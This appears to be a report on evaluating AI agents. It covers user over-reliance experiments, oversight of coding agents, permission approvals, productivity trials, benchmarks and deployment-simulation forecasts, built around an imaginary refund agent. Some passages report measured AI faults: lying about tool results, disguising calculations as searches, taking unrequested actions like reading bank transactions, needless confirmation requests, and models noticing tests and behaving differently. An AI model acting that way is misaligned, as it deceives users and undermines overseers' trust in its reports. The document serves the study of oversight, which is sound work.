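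relative self-reliance = right first decisions kept despite wrong advice / all right first decisions followed by wrong advice

Suppose the 100 cases above went to a member of the shop's staff. In the 80 cases where the agent was right, her first decision was wrong 20 times, and she switched to the agent's answer in 16 of them, so her relative AI reliance is 80%. In the 20 cases where the agent was wrong, her first decision was right 10 times, and she kept it in 6 of them, so her relative self-reliance is 60%. In the other 10, she had already made the same mistake as the agent. She therefore accepted 14 of the agent's errors, but the agent misled her in only 4 of them. Working with the agent raised her correct decisions from 70 to 82.

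This method suits staff who approve refunds, but asking them to decide first loses much of the time the agent was supposed to save, and may make them think harder than they normally would. It also assumes that the agent gives a single piece of advice, which people either accept or reject. Ibrahim and colleagues note that people often accept part of a language model's output, and that its influence builds up over a conversation. For example, a customer might accept the agent's amount but not its choice of card. The team can handle partial acceptance by scoring the amount, the recipient and the explanation separately.

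### Questionnaires, interventions and willingness to delegate again

Questionnaires show what people believe and why. A standard one about trust in automation includes questions on whether the system seems reliable and understandable and whether its developers mean well. Low scores for understandability might lead the shop to rewrite the agent's explanations. But a general score cannot show whether trust is calibrated. To check calibration, the team asks about each result separately and compares the answers with the agent's actual success rate on each kind of request. Ibrahim and colleagues recommend a similar comparison for behaviour, using a curve that plots how often people rely on the system against how often it is correct.

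Researchers test whether people notice errors by planting some and counting how many participants find. Researchers should record noticing an error separately from correcting it, since a person may see that a refund is wrong without knowing the right amount.

A person intervenes when they stop the agent, or reject or change one of its actions. The number of interventions is hard to interpret unless the team knows which actions needed one. For example, someone who changes five correct refunds and misses an incorrect one has intervened more than someone who changes only the incorrect one, but has supervised the agent worse.

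Finally, the team can ask whether people would use the agent again, as Zhou and colleagues did after each conversation in their study of simulated customers. A yes is weak evidence that their trust is well calibrated. Participants in *AI usage patterns are shaped by perceived gains in human agency* (2026) considered whether the way chatbots made them feel was worth continuing for, even after serious failures. The team can learn more by asking which tasks people would delegate next time. For example, someone who would give the agent simple returns but not disputed charges has noticed where it is weak.

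### The plan-then-execute experiment

*Plan-Then-Execute* (He, Demartini and Gadiraju, 2025) tested whether people judge an agent more accurately when they take part in its work. The study recruited 248 participants through Prolific, an online platform for paid studies. The agent ran on GPT-3.5-turbo in a simulated environment. It wrote a step-by-step plan, then turned each main step into one action, such as buying currency.

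Each participant worked through six everyday tasks in random order. People in a pilot study had rated three as riskier: exchanging currency, repaying a credit card and booking a television repair. The other three were setting alarms, booking flights and planning a trip to Japan.

The study had four groups of 60 to 64 people. The first accepted whatever the agent planned and did. The second could check each action and approve, correct or replace it. The third could edit the plan by adding, deleting, rewriting or splitting steps, and the fourth could do both. For each task, participants said whether they trusted the plan to lead to a correct outcome, and later whether they trusted the execution. The researchers counted trust as calibrated when a participant trusted a flawless plan or distrusted a flawed one, and scored trust in the execution the same way.

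| What participants could change | Plan quality (1 to 5) | Correct executions | Calibrated trust in plan | Calibrated trust in execution |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 3.8 | 54% | 51% | 66% |
| Actions | 3.8 | 53% | 50% | 65% |
| Plan | 3.6 | 47% | 50% | 64% |
| Both | 3.7 | 56% | 50% | 65% |

The last column leaves out cases in which a participant's edits had made the plan worse. Involvement did not improve calibration at either stage, and its effect on performance depended on the task:

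- In the currency exchange, the plan put a purchase and a sale into one step, so the agent carried out only one of them. Nobody got a correct result without editing the plan. Among those who could edit it, 10% to 13% did.
- For the trip to Japan, the plan was correct, but the agent usually chose an itinerary that did not match the request. Checking the actions raised the success rate from 6% to 23%.
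- The plan for the alarms was also correct, and here editing did harm. The agent succeeded for 95% of the people who could change nothing, but for only 75% of those who could edit the plan.

Most participants used the controls they had. Of the 121 who could edit plans, 104 edited at least one, and of the 124 who could change actions, 114 did so. But the average success rate barely improved.

Involvement also had drawbacks. People who could edit plans were less confident in the planning, and people who checked actions were less confident in the execution. Involvement in planning significantly affected mental demand, time pressure and frustration, while involvement in execution affected effort and people's sense of how well they had done. Doing both produced a higher mental load. The lower confidence would have been useful if people had been less confident specifically when the work was flawed,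 but the calibration scores show no sign of this.

The results for single tasks explain the scores of about 50%. These are the figures for participants who could change nothing:

| Task | Plan | Participants who trusted the plan | Agent succeeded |
|---|---|---|---|
| Currency exchange | Flawed | 89% | 0% |
| Credit card | Flawed | 79% | 78% |
| Television repair | Flawed | 90% | 44% |
| Alarms | Correct | 94% | 95% |
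| Flights | Correct | 87% | 98% |
| Trip to Japan | Correct | 81% | 6% |

On average, 86% of these participants trusted the flawed plans and 87% trusted the correct ones. With three plans of each kind, anyone who trusts every plan gets a calibration score of 50%.

The score has a weakness because the question was about the outcome, but the researchers scored answers by the quality of the plan. Trusting the credit card plan therefore counted as a mistake even though the agent usually succeeded, and trusting the Japan plan counted as correct even though the agent nearly always failed. Scoring by outcome would not change the main finding, because trust stayed between 79% and 94% while success ranged from 0% to 98%.

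All three riskier tasks also had flawed plans, so the experiment cannot separate the effect of risk from the effect of plan quality. GPT-3.5-turbo is several generations old, so its success rates are weak evidence about agents in late 2026. The experiment provides better evidence about how people read plans.

### Why plausible plans misled people

The plans were clearly organised and covered most of what each task required. One participant wrote that they looked nice and left no room for improvement. But a reader can see only whether the steps make sense, and some of the failures had other causes. The currency plan failed because each main step produced only one action, a rule that the tutorial had explained but that was easy to forget when reading a sensible list of steps. The error in the Japan trip happened after the plan was complete.

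Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues (2026), in *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight*, found a similar problem with an agent that uses a web browser. Twelve people judged its finished answers using three kinds of summary. They recognized wrong answers 39% of the time with a flowchart of the agent's process, 52% with a summary that cited evidence, and 65% with a list of the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions. People who accepted wrong answers often said the process had seemed reasonable. The tasks were not balanced across the three designs, so the differences are only suggestive.

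The imaginary refund agent could say "I checked the delivery date and applied the return policy", but this would sound just as reasonable if it had read the wrong date. If it instead says "Delivered 2 May, claim received 20 May, limit 30 days", the customer can compare those details with her own records.

A better display may not improve people's judgement. Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues built a new interface around the requirements and assumptions, then tested it with twelve other people. They reported effects as Hedges' g, the difference between two averages in standard deviations. Participants recognised errors faster with the new interface (−0.65), but their accuracy hardly changed (0.18). When they accepted a wrong answer, they were considerably more confident in it (0.85). These estimates are rough because the sample was so small. A team that had asked only about confidence would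 have counted the interface as a success.

### Supervising newer agents

In *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) studied how people go from checking an agent's work to correcting it. Each of 36 participants completed six short programming tasks with a coding agent, in two rounds of three. In each round, one piece of code was correct, one had a fault that made the supplied tests fail, and one had a silent fault that the tests missed. The researchers warned participants in the instructions that the tests covered only basic functions.

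Participants fixed 28 of the 71 silent faults with usable results, so over-reliance was about 61%. The table shows how far they got in their checks.

| Stage | Cases, out of 71 |
|---|---|
| Did some check beyond the supplied tests | 65 |
| Checked a risk specific to the task | 40 |
| Produced evidence that exposed the fault | 35 |
| Recognised the fault | 30 |
| Fixed it | 26 |

They fixed the other two without a targeted check. The largest loss is between the first two rows. People did check, but often by rerunning the example they had been given or asking the agent to review its own code. A reminder to check would not have helped them much, because they needed to know what to check.

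Participants' confidence ratings were almost no help in predicting whether they had missed a fault. In 34 of the 43 cases where the fault remained, they rated their confidence at 4 or 5 out of 5. After they saw their first-round results, the share of silent faults they fixed rose from 28% to 51%, but their confidence hardly changed. Time spent on a task was a better indicator, averaging 10.8 minutes when they fixed the fault and 5.8 minutes when they did not.

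Vigilance may also fade quickly. Participants fixed 12 of 24 silent faults that came right after a visible failure, but only 1 of 11 when a correct task came in between. The second figure comes from six people, and Dissanayake and colleagues call the pattern suggestive.

*Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026) analysed data from 113 people outside the software industry, who were closer to a shop's customers. They supervised a simulated assistant through a scripted day in which seven of its 18 actions went beyond what the user had requested, such as reading recent bank transactions. People who had to approve every action allowed 94% of the necessary ones and 40% of the unrequested ones, taking about eight seconds per action.

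Another group set rules in advance to allow, forbid or ask about four kinds of action. They chose "ask" for 81% of the rules, then approved 67% of the unrequested actions they were asked about. Overall, the share of unrequested actions they blocked was about 20 percentage points lower than among people who reviewed every action one by one. Both groups reported a high sense of control. The comparison is not fully randomised, because Yan assigned all the later recruits to the group with rules.

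People also sometimes want an agent to take actions they did not request. Among the people who approved every action, 88% allowed a call to the airport to confirm a flight, but only 21% allowed a public post about the trip. Researchers have to tell participants clearly what the agent may do before counting approvals as errors.

Studies need to measure how people approve actions separately from how they accept results. Wu, Wermke and colleagues (2026), in *From Delegation to Action Approval*, surveyed 203 developers who use coding agents. Of those who said they carefully reviewed most or all of the code, 61% also said they often approved at least one type of action without close review. These are self-reports, but people can clearly be careful about results and less careful about actions. A member of the shop's staff might check every refund amount and still approve, without close review,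 a request to read a customer's entire payment history.

### A study plan for the refund agent

Suppose the shop wants to know whether customers notice when the imaginary refund agent wrongly refuses or underpays them, and whether showing the relevant facts would help. It should first recruit recent customers of different ages and with different experience of online shopping. Twenty of the 22 experiments that Raees and Papangelis reviewed used laypeople or crowd workers, and many used tasks unrelated to the participants' expertise. If staff will approve refunds, the shop should test them separately. Knowledge of the task can matter a great deal. In Dissanayake and colleagues' study, beginners fixed 17% of silent faults and advanced programmers fixed 57%.

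The errors should come from the agent's real failures in the sandbox, chosen at random within each kind of request. If the researchers invent errors, their choices largely determine the result, because some errors are much easier to notice than others. Detection of silent faults ranged from 8% to 75% across Dissanayake and colleagues' tasks. Participants receive an order history and a copy of the policy, read the agent's reply and decide whether to accept or contest it. Replaying saved conversations gives everyone the same errors, but participants can't ask the agent their own questions. The team can check how much this matters by letting a smaller group talk to the live agent in the sandbox.

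Half the participants see only the agent's reply. The other half also see the dates, prices and policy sentence behind the decision. This fuller display is better if it reduces over-reliance without increasing under-reliance by as much.

Each participant attends three sessions, a week apart, with ten cases per session, two of them wrong. With 60 people in each group, that gives 360 wrong results per group. But six decisions by the same person are not six independent pieces of evidence, because a trusting person tends to accept them all. If m is the number of wrong results per person and r is the correlation between one person's decisions, then:

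effective number = total / (1 + (m − 1) × r)

With m = 6 and r = 0.3, the 360 decisions give about as much information as 144 independent ones. An over-reliance rate of 70% then has a 95% margin of error of about 7.5 points, and the study has an 80% chance of detecting a 15-point difference between the groups. Treating all 360 decisions as independent would make the result look much more precise than it is.

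One wrong result in five is far more than customers would see, and frequent errors may keep participants alert. The team could add a group of 60 people who see 29 correct results and one error near the end. That group's margin of error would be about 12 points, but that is small enough to show whether a long run of correct results makes people much less careful.

Results can change considerably over repeated sessions. In Dissanayake and colleagues' study, participants left 72% of silent faults unresolved in the first round and 49% in the second. The team should report each session separately and decide beforehand whether participants will see their results between sessions, since feedback teaches them to look for errors.

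Before collecting data, the team writes down its main measures, its rules for excluding participants and the result that would justify the new display. Yan registered the outcomes and exclusion rules publicly in advance. Exclusion rules need particular care because they can make results look better by removing the people who work worst with the agent. For example, a study by He and colleagues removed four people who had produced more than three low-quality plans. Strict attention checks carry a similar risk, because some real customers also read carelessly.

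### Low stakes and short trials

Participants may behave differently from customers because they have nothing to lose. One programmer in Dissanayake and colleagues' study said that the tasks felt low-stakes and that they would have done more checking on more serious ones. Customers with their own money at stake may therefore notice more errors. But another participant suspected a trap after failing a task and checked more thoroughly from then on. A customer answering messages on a train doesn't expect a trap, so a study could also underestimate over-reliance.

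Pay tied to results reduces the problem, but the amount has to justify the effort. In the study by He and colleagues, participants earned a bonus of 5 pence for each high-quality plan and each correct result. At their hourly rate of £8.10, 5 pence is worth about 22 seconds of work, so spending longer than that on a check to earn one more bonus was hardly worthwhile. The shop could pay participants €1 for each case that ends with the correct refund. It would also need to attach a penalty to contesting, such as a two-minute wait, or participants would do best by contesting every case.

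Another objection is that trust takes weeks to form, so a study limited to a single session would miss how it develops. *Open Questions Towards Skill-Sustaining Reliance in Reflective AI Engagement* (2026) reports that most experiments on AI-assisted decisions measure trust and reliance within a single session. It cites a field study in which logistics experts came to trust an AI system over time even though they recognised its imperfections.

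Oh and colleagues gave participants records of simulated weeks with an assistant and asked them to rate their trust as of days 2, 4 and 7. This is a quick way to compare different patterns of behaviour by the agent. But someone who reads about a week in a few minutes hasn't waited for a refund or got used to the agent, so longer trials are still necessary.

The shop's own staff can review the agent's proposed refunds on real cases for several weeks, approving or correcting each one before any money moves. The team tells them that some cases are tests, adds a few known errors from the sandbox to their queue, and blocks payment on those cases. Staff work with their usual responsibilities and time pressure, and the team can see whether they catch fewer errors in the fourth week than in the first. Their supervision may still change over months of real use.

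Staff know the policy better than customers do, so the shop can't use the staff's detection rate to predict how many customers will notice a wrongful refusal. The objection about time matters less for customers, though. Someone who contacts the shop twice a year gets little practice with the agent, so a first session may resemble her experience better than several weeks of use would.

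## Measuring whether the agent is useful before release

An agent's success rate doesn't measure the time people spend using it. An agent can complete most of its tasks and still take up more of people's time than it saves, because someone has to explain each task, check the result and redo the work when the agent fails. If they miss a failure, fixing it later may take much longer than the task itself.

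### Counting the time

For a job that a person could also do alone, the expected time with the agent is:

time per job = briefing + review + (chance of a caught failure × time to redo the job) + (chance of a missed failure × cost of a missed failure)

Suppose a job takes someone 60 minutes by hand. With the agent, she spends 5 minutes briefing it and 15 reviewing its work. The agent succeeds 70% of the time, and she catches every failure and redoes the failed jobs by hand. The expected time is 20 + 0.3 × 60 = 38 minutes, so the agent saves her 22 minutes per job on average. It would break even at a success rate of one third, when she would spend 20 minutes on briefing and review and an average of 40 on redoing failed jobs.

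If she misses 5 of the 30 failures in every 100 jobs, and each missed failure adds 300 minutes, the expected time rises to 20 + 0.25 × 60 + 0.05 × 300, or 50 minutes, which removes more than half of the saving. If she misses one failure in six regardless of the agent's success rate, the average failure adds 100 minutes and the break-even success rate rises to 60%.

She could try to save time by skipping the review:

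| Minutes per job | Briefing and review | Redoing caught failures | Missed failures | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reviews and catches every failure | 20 | 18 | 0 | 38 |
| Reviews and misses 5 of 30 failures | 20 | 15 | 15 | 50 |
| Does not review | 5 | 0 | 90 | 95 |

If she didn't review the agent's work, she would be better off doing the job by hand. Skipping review would save time over her imperfect review only if the agent succeeded on more than 92.5% of jobs, and one disastrous error could cancel that saving. Over-reliance also takes up more of her time, because she misses failures she would otherwise have caught.

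The calculation is more useful when done separately for each kind of job than for the average. Suppose the agent's 70% success rate is an average of 95% on half the jobs and 45% on the other half, and she still misses one failure in six. With the agent, jobs in the first half take 25 minutes each and jobs in the second half take 75. If she does the second half by hand, her average falls from 50 minutes to 42.5, even though the agent hasn't improved.

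When the imaginary refund agent answers customers directly, nobody briefs it or reviews its work, so it takes up staff time mainly when it fails. Suppose staff would spend 6 minutes on each conversation without it. With it, 3% of conversations lead to complaints that take 15 minutes each, and another 1% contain errors that surface months later and take an hour each. Staff then spend an average of 0.45 + 0.6, or about 1 minute, per conversation, so the agent saves them about 5 minutes. The hidden errors take more staff time than the complaints, but the shop's weekly figures include only the complaints.

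### Would an expert accept the work?

The formula depends on what counts as success, and automatic tests can pass work that is not good enough. One remedy is to ask the people who normally decide whether to accept such work, such as the maintainers who choose which proposed changes to merge into an open-source project. After adjusting for inconsistency in maintainers' decisions, METR (2026) found that they would not merge roughly half of the agent-written changes that had passed the tests of SWE-bench Verified. The agents dated from mid-2024 to late 2025.

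Suppose an agent passes the tests on 60% of the 60-minute jobs, and the reviewer catches every failure. The expected time is 44 minutes. If maintainers would reject half of the passing work, the success rate drops to 30% and the expected time rises to 62 minutes, slightly longer than doing the job without the agent. This may be too pessimistic, since a rejected change may need only a small repair. METR notes that the agents had no chance to revise their work after feedback, a chance a human developer would have.

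FrontierCode is a benchmark built around whether a project's maintainer would accept a change. Its developer, Cognition, makes the coding agent Devin. *Introducing FrontierCode* (Lu, Pan and colleagues, 2026) describes how maintainers of 36 open-source projects created the original tasks, spending more than 40 hours on each, and wrote the criteria for accepting a solution. Some criteria are blockers, meaning a maintainer would refuse any change that failed one. Blockers cover correctness and sometimes speed or edits to unrelated files. Other criteria, such as readability, affect only the score. A solution scores zero if it fails any blocker and otherwise earns a weighted share of the points.

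In one task, the agent has to send every warning in a program through a new function. Claude Opus 4.8 consistently sent only the first line of a multi-line warning through the function and printed the other lines directly. The program's output was the same, so a test of its behaviour would have passed. But the work failed a blocking requirement because, if someone later changed where the function sends warnings, the remaining lines would still go to the old place.

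FrontierCode also runs the agent's own tests on the original, faulty code. The tests should fail there, because a test that passes on faulty code cannot detect the bug. Each task's author checked the grading criteria by trying to pass with a deliberately bad solution, then writing a valid solution unlike the reference to see whether the graders would wrongly reject it.

Cognition's *FrontierCode 2.0* (2026) has larger tasks from more projects than version 1.1 and puts more weight on requirements that the agent has to infer. For example, if a request mentions a bug in one part of the code, the agent should also fix the same bug in a parallel part. The new version separates models that had similar scores on the old one. Claude Opus 5.5 scored 54.6% on version 1.1 and 45.5% on version 2.0, while Kimi K3 fell from 44.2% to 17.7%. A company that had chosen Kimi K3 because it was only ten points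 behind might have to reconsider.

Claude Fable 5.2 had the best score in Anthropic's November 2026 comparison, 49.1%, but this is not the share of its changes that maintainers would merge. At least 49.1% of its solutions must have passed every blocker, because no solution can earn more than full marks. If those that passed earned 80% of the points on average, they would make up about 61% of all its solutions.

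Code and model graders apply the maintainers' criteria, so the result is a prediction of what maintainers would decide if they read each solution. Epoch AI's *FrontierCode 1.1* says that in the earlier version, the agent receives one project and one issue and works on it alone. The benchmark therefore doesn't measure how well an agent responds to a reviewer's comments, or how long the review takes. A company with private code also has its own conventions and faces different consequences when a fault gets through. It could borrow the method by asking its senior engineers to write down what would stop them from approving each of 20 recent changes, then grading the agent's attempts at the same work against those criteria.

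### Comparing the agent's work with a professional's

Many kinds of work, such as animation and floor plans, have no automatic tests. Evaluators can instead compare the agent's result with one that a professional produced from the same instructions. *Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues, 2025) does this for 240 projects, most of which came from freelancers on Upwork. The projects cover 23 categories of work, including product design, architecture, game development and data analysis. The professionals needed a median of 11.5 hours per project, and the median price was $200.

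The agent receives the original brief and files. Three trained evaluators then compare its work with the professional's and judge whether a reasonable client would accept it as the commissioned work. The automation rate is the share of projects on which a majority consider the agent's work at least as good as the professional's. Mazeika and colleagues tried detailed checklists first, but found that work could satisfy every item and still fall short of professional standards.

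At launch in October 2025, the best agent, Manus, had an automation rate of 2.5%. Its successes were worth $1,720 of a possible $143,991, or 1.2%, so it had mostly completed cheaper projects. Across the agents tested, 36% of the results were incomplete and 18% had corrupted files. Videos that ran for seconds when the client had asked for minutes were a common problem.

Scores have risen enormously since then. Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.2 on 9 November 2026, as it announced in *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2*. The company's product page, *Claude Fable 5.2*, includes these results:

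| Model | Remote Labor Index | FrontierCode 2.0 |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 41.3% | 49.1% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 21.3% | 45.5% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 20.8% | 42.8% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 17.9% | 32.4% |

Opus 5.5 scores close to Fable 5.2 on FrontierCode but completes about half as many freelance projects. A software company might therefore choose Opus 5.5 because it is cheaper, while a design studio would have more reason to pay for Fable 5.2.

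The formula shows what the rise from 2.5% to 41.3% could mean for a client. Suppose a project takes 11.5 hours by hand, the brief already exists, and the client spends an hour reviewing the agent's work and catches every failure. With the 2.5% agent, the expected time is 1 + 0.975 × 11.5, or 12.2 hours, so trying the agent first wastes time. With the 41.3% agent, it is 7.8 hours, a saving of about a third. An agent that still fails on most projects can therefore be useful if the client recognises the failures.

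Clients may find it harder than the evaluators did to spot failures in an agent's work. The evaluators could compare the work with the professional's finished version, which clients don't have. A corrupted file is easy to notice, but as agents improve, the remaining failures will probably be less obvious.

The evaluators' reliability is also uncertain at the new scores. They agreed 94.4% of the time in the original study, but nearly all the work they saw was bad. Two evaluators who each passed a random 3% of it would have agreed about as often. Mazeika and colleagues expect agreement to fall as the agents' work becomes more complex, and suggest using more experienced evaluators and longer evaluations.

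The index also leaves out much of what a particular customer would experience, and none of its projects resembles a week of refund requests. The professional who had done each project supplied its brief, so the instructions were sufficient. A customer who writes her own brief may forget something the agent would need to ask about, but the index excludes projects that require talking to the client. It also excludes teamwork and work whose value takes time to appear, such as improving a website's position in search results.

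### Randomised trials with and without the agent

In a randomised trial, researchers randomly decide whether a person may use AI for each job, then compare how long the jobs take. This comparison captures the combined effect of all the terms in the formula that show up during the work, so nobody has to estimate them separately. It misses errors that surface later unless someone looks for them.

The simplest design gives everyone the same task and compares people who have AI features with people who don't. In a study by Paradis, Grey and colleagues (2024), *How much does AI impact development speed?*, 96 Google engineers did one complex programming task. Those with AI features took about 21% less time, though the confidence interval was wide. Using a single task prevents differences between tasks from distorting the comparison, but the result may not apply to the engineers' other work.

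Becker, Rush and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity*, studied developers doing their own work. Their trial at METR had 16 developers, who had contributed to their projects for an average of five years. Each developer listed real issues to work on and forecast how long they would take with and without AI. The researchers then randomly chose whether generative AI was allowed for each issue. When it was allowed, developers could use any AI tools they liked, or none. Developers logged their time on every issue, including changes after another developer's review, and usually recorded their screens.

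The developers completed 246 issues, which took two hours on average. Issues took 19% longer when AI was allowed, with a 95% confidence interval from 2% to 39% longer. Before starting, the developers had forecast that AI would reduce their time by 24%, and afterwards they estimated that it had reduced their time by 20%.

The developers' forecasts were still useful for the analysis. The issues in the AI group happened to be slightly harder, according to the forecasts, and adjusting for this reduced the slowdown from 34% in the raw averages to 19%. The developers also predicted reasonably well which issues would take longest, but they were wrong about the effect of AI.

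Several of the losses in the formula appeared in this trial. Developers accepted less than 44% of the AI's suggestions, and most reported making major changes to clean up its code. When AI was allowed, they spent about 9% of their time reviewing and cleaning up its output and another 4% waiting for it. They knew their projects well enough to work quickly alone, while the AI lacked much of the unwritten knowledge they relied on. Becker and colleagues caution that their data can only suggest causes, and that the same tools might have saved time on small new projects or in unfamiliar code.

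Counting output would have given the opposite impression. Developers wrote 47% more lines of code per forecast hour of work when AI was allowed. Earlier field studies had reported gains of 14% to 51% in lines of code, commits or pull requests, all of which can increase without developers getting more useful work done. Becker and colleagues avoided this problem by having developers define each issue before learning whether they could use AI on it.

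The slowdown is now out of date, because the developers mostly used Claude 3.5 and 3.7 Sonnet between February and June 2025, and the best agents in late 2026 can do far more. The trial is still a reason to time the work rather than rely on users' impressions, since the developers believed AI had sped them up when it had slowed them down.

METR started a larger trial with newer tools in August 2025. METR (2026) reported results from 57 developers and more than 800 tasks:

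| Developers | Estimated change in time with AI | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| 10 from the first trial | 18% less | 38% less to 9% more |
| 47 newly recruited | 4% less | 15% less to 9% more |

Neither group shows a clear effect, and METR considers the data unreliable because developers had become unwilling to work without AI. Some declined to take part, and 30% to 50% of participants said they had held back some tasks they did not want to do without AI. One developer finished none of the tasks assigned to be done without it. Lower pay, at $50 an hour instead of $150, probably also made recruitment harder.

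If developers withhold the tasks that AI speeds up most, a trial can miss most of the benefit. For example, if AI saves 50% of the time on a third of tasks and 5% on the rest, and all tasks would take equally long without AI, the average saving is 20%. If developers withhold the tasks with the 50% saving, the trial finds a saving of only 5%. METR therefore thinks that the true saving was probably larger than its estimates, and that developers were faster with AI in early 2026 than a year before. It calls its data very weak evidence about how much faster they were.

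Agents also made time harder to measure. Some developers worked on an unrelated task while an agent was running, or ran several agents at once, so they struggled to report how long each task took. METR is considering shorter, more intensive experiments, fixed tasks, and trials that assign each developer to work entirely with or without AI. The last option would stop developers from choosing tasks according to the condition, but it might lead more of them to refuse to participate, and it needs a larger sample to detect the same effect.

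### A trial with the shop's own work

None of these results can replace a trial on the customer's own jobs. Suppose the shop wants staff to use the imaginary refund agent to prepare decisions on disputed charges, a job that takes 20 minutes by hand. Unlike METR, the shop assigns the work, so staff cannot hold back disputes they would rather do with the agent. When a dispute arrives, a computer randomly assigns it to be handled with or without the agent. Staff record their own working time, excluding time spent on other cases while the agent runs.

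The number of disputes depends on how much handling times vary. If s is the standard deviation of the logarithm of the times and d is the difference to detect on the same scale, an 80% chance of detecting it requires about:

disputes per group = 16 × s² / d²

A typical spread might be s = 0.6, and a 10% saving corresponds to d = 0.105. The shop then needs a little over 500 disputes per group. If every staff member handles disputes in both groups, differences between fast and slow workers won't distort the result.

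An experienced employee should then audit the decisions in both groups, because staff also make mistakes without the agent. The auditor shouldn't know which decisions the agent prepared. Suppose the agent saves 6 minutes per dispute and the audit finds no missed errors among 500 decisions. At 95% confidence, the true rate of missed errors could still be as high as 0.6%. If a missed error takes 300 minutes to deal with, this adds at most 1.8 minutes per dispute, and the agent is still worth using. If it takes 3,000 minutes, for example because the agent disclosed someone's payment history, the possible loss is 18 minutes per dispute, three times the saving. For errors this serious, the shop needs staged cases in the sandbox as well as the trial.

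The shop should also count the time and money customers lose because of the agent. If staff save 6 minutes but each customer spends 10 more answering the agent's questions, the agent has mostly moved the work to customers. Wrongful refusals need particular attention because €45 wrongly withheld from a customer appears in the shop's accounts as a saving.

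## Forecasting live behaviour by replaying past conversations

Difficult test cases help developers find an agent's weaknesses, but developers also need a forecast of ordinary use to estimate how many people those weaknesses will affect. The *GPT-5.5 System Card* (2026), OpenAI's safety report on the model, reports that GPT-5.5 broke the company's harassment policy in 17.8% of its replies to prompts that earlier models had handled badly. For ordinary ChatGPT conversations, OpenAI forecast a rate of about 0.056%, roughly 300 times lower.

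Models also often recognise hand-written tests as tests, and may behave differently as a result.

OpenAI produced the lower figure with deployment simulation, which replays past user conversations through an unreleased model to forecast how it will behave once released. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, 2026) explains the method and compares its forecasts with what happened after release.

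### How a replay works

1. The team draws user messages at random from recent conversations with the current model.
2. It keeps each conversation up to and including the chosen message and deletes everything after it.
3. The unreleased model writes the next reply, in an environment as close as possible to the live product.
4. An automated audit searches the new replies for kinds of fault that the team is not yet tracking.
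5. The team adds any important new faults to its list, then freezes the instructions for the model that grades each fault.
6. The share of replies with a given fault becomes the forecast of its live rate, which the team can publish and use in deciding on release.
7. After release, the team runs the same graders on live conversations with the new model. It checks whether it missed any kind of fault, whether each rate moved in the forecast direction, and how close the forecasts were.

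The graders have to stay the same because a stricter grader after release would make the model look worse than forecast.

Suppose a customer told the imaginary refund agent that her lamp had arrived broken. The current version asked for a photo, and she sent one. The replay stops there, and the new version writes the next reply. The forecast counts replies, not conversations. If the agent writes four replies per conversation, its 50,000 weekly conversations contain 200,000 replies, so a fault rate of 20 per 100,000 replies means 40 faults a week.

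The new version continues from whatever the old version did before the cut. If the new version tends to skip the identity check, only replays cut before that check will show this, because in later ones the old version has already done it. The customer also never responds to the new reply. Williams and colleagues tried simulating several turns in preliminary experiments, but this did not meaningfully improve their estimates.

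### Forecasts for three releases

The study used about 1.3 million ChatGPT conversations with four models (GPT-5, GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4) from August 2025 to March 2026. Williams and colleagues forecast the rates of 20 faults for each of the last three models. Eleven were kinds of harmful content, such as hate or encouragement of emotional dependence. The other nine were mostly forms of deception, such as lying about what a tool had returned.

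The forecasts for GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2 were retrospective. For GPT-5.4, the researchers registered forecasts before release. After release, they improved their replay software and registered new forecasts before looking at the live results, so they could not have fitted the new forecasts to those results.

They measured error as a ratio:

error = the larger of forecast / actual and actual / forecast

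If the actual rate is 10 per 100,000, forecasts of 15 and 6.67 are both off by a factor of 1.5. A ratio suits faults whose rates differ greatly, because a miss of 5 per 100,000 is trivial for a common fault and serious for a rare one. To avoid dividing by zero, the researchers calculated each rate as (K + ½) / (N + 1), where K is the number of faults and N the number of replies.

The table shows the rates of six of the faults per 100,000 replies. Calculator hacking means using a web browser as a calculator while presenting this as a search.

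| Fault | GPT-5.2, live | GPT-5.4, forecast | GPT-5.4, live |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lying about tools | 65.0 | 198.2 | 206.8 |
| Needless requests for confirmation | 45.0 | 22.6 | 17.6 |
| Hate | 17.9 | 25.1 | 39.0 |
| Harassment | 56.0 | 36.5 | 63.4 |
| Fabricated facts | 267.7 | 127.2 | 322.3 |
| Calculator hacking | 11.0 | 1.7 | 35.2 |

In the first three rows, the forecast was closer to the actual rate than GPT-5.2's live rate was. The first forecast would have been especially valuable, because it predicted that lying about tools would triple. In the last three rows, assuming no change from GPT-5.2 would have been more accurate. Calculator hacking was 21 times as common as forecast.

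Across all three releases, forecast and live rates had a correlation of 0.91 on a logarithmic scale. OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) reports a median error of 1.5. An earlier model's rates can do about as well on both measures, because some faults are a hundred times as common as others and their order changes little from one model to the next. For GPT-5.4, the published rates give a correlation with live rates of about 0.88 for the forecasts and 0.87 for GPT-5.2's old rates. The median error is about 1.5 for both.

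Williams and colleagues' own statistical test also found no overall gain over assuming the previous rates. It used a score that measures how improbable the observed number of faults would be if the forecast were right:

score = −[K × ln p + (N − K) × ln(1 − p)] / N

Here p is the forecast rate, and a lower score is better. The forecasts scored better than the old rates on 11 of the 20 faults, but slightly worse on average (p-value 0.66). This average depends heavily on common faults. The forecast for fabricated facts was too low by a factor of 2.5, which worsened the average more than the 21-fold error on calculator hacking.

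The forecasts had smaller ratio errors than the old rates on 8 of the 11 faults whose live rates changed by a factor of at least 1.5, and on only 3 of the other 9. A developer most needs to know about the larger changes, but before release nobody knows which faults will change that much.

### Predicting the direction of change

A team deciding on release may only need to know whether a fault will become more or less common. For faults whose frequency changed by a factor of at least 1.5, the replays predicted the direction correctly 84% of the time. For the faults in this group that also had a set of difficult prompts, the replays were right 92% of the time, compared with 54% for the prompts.

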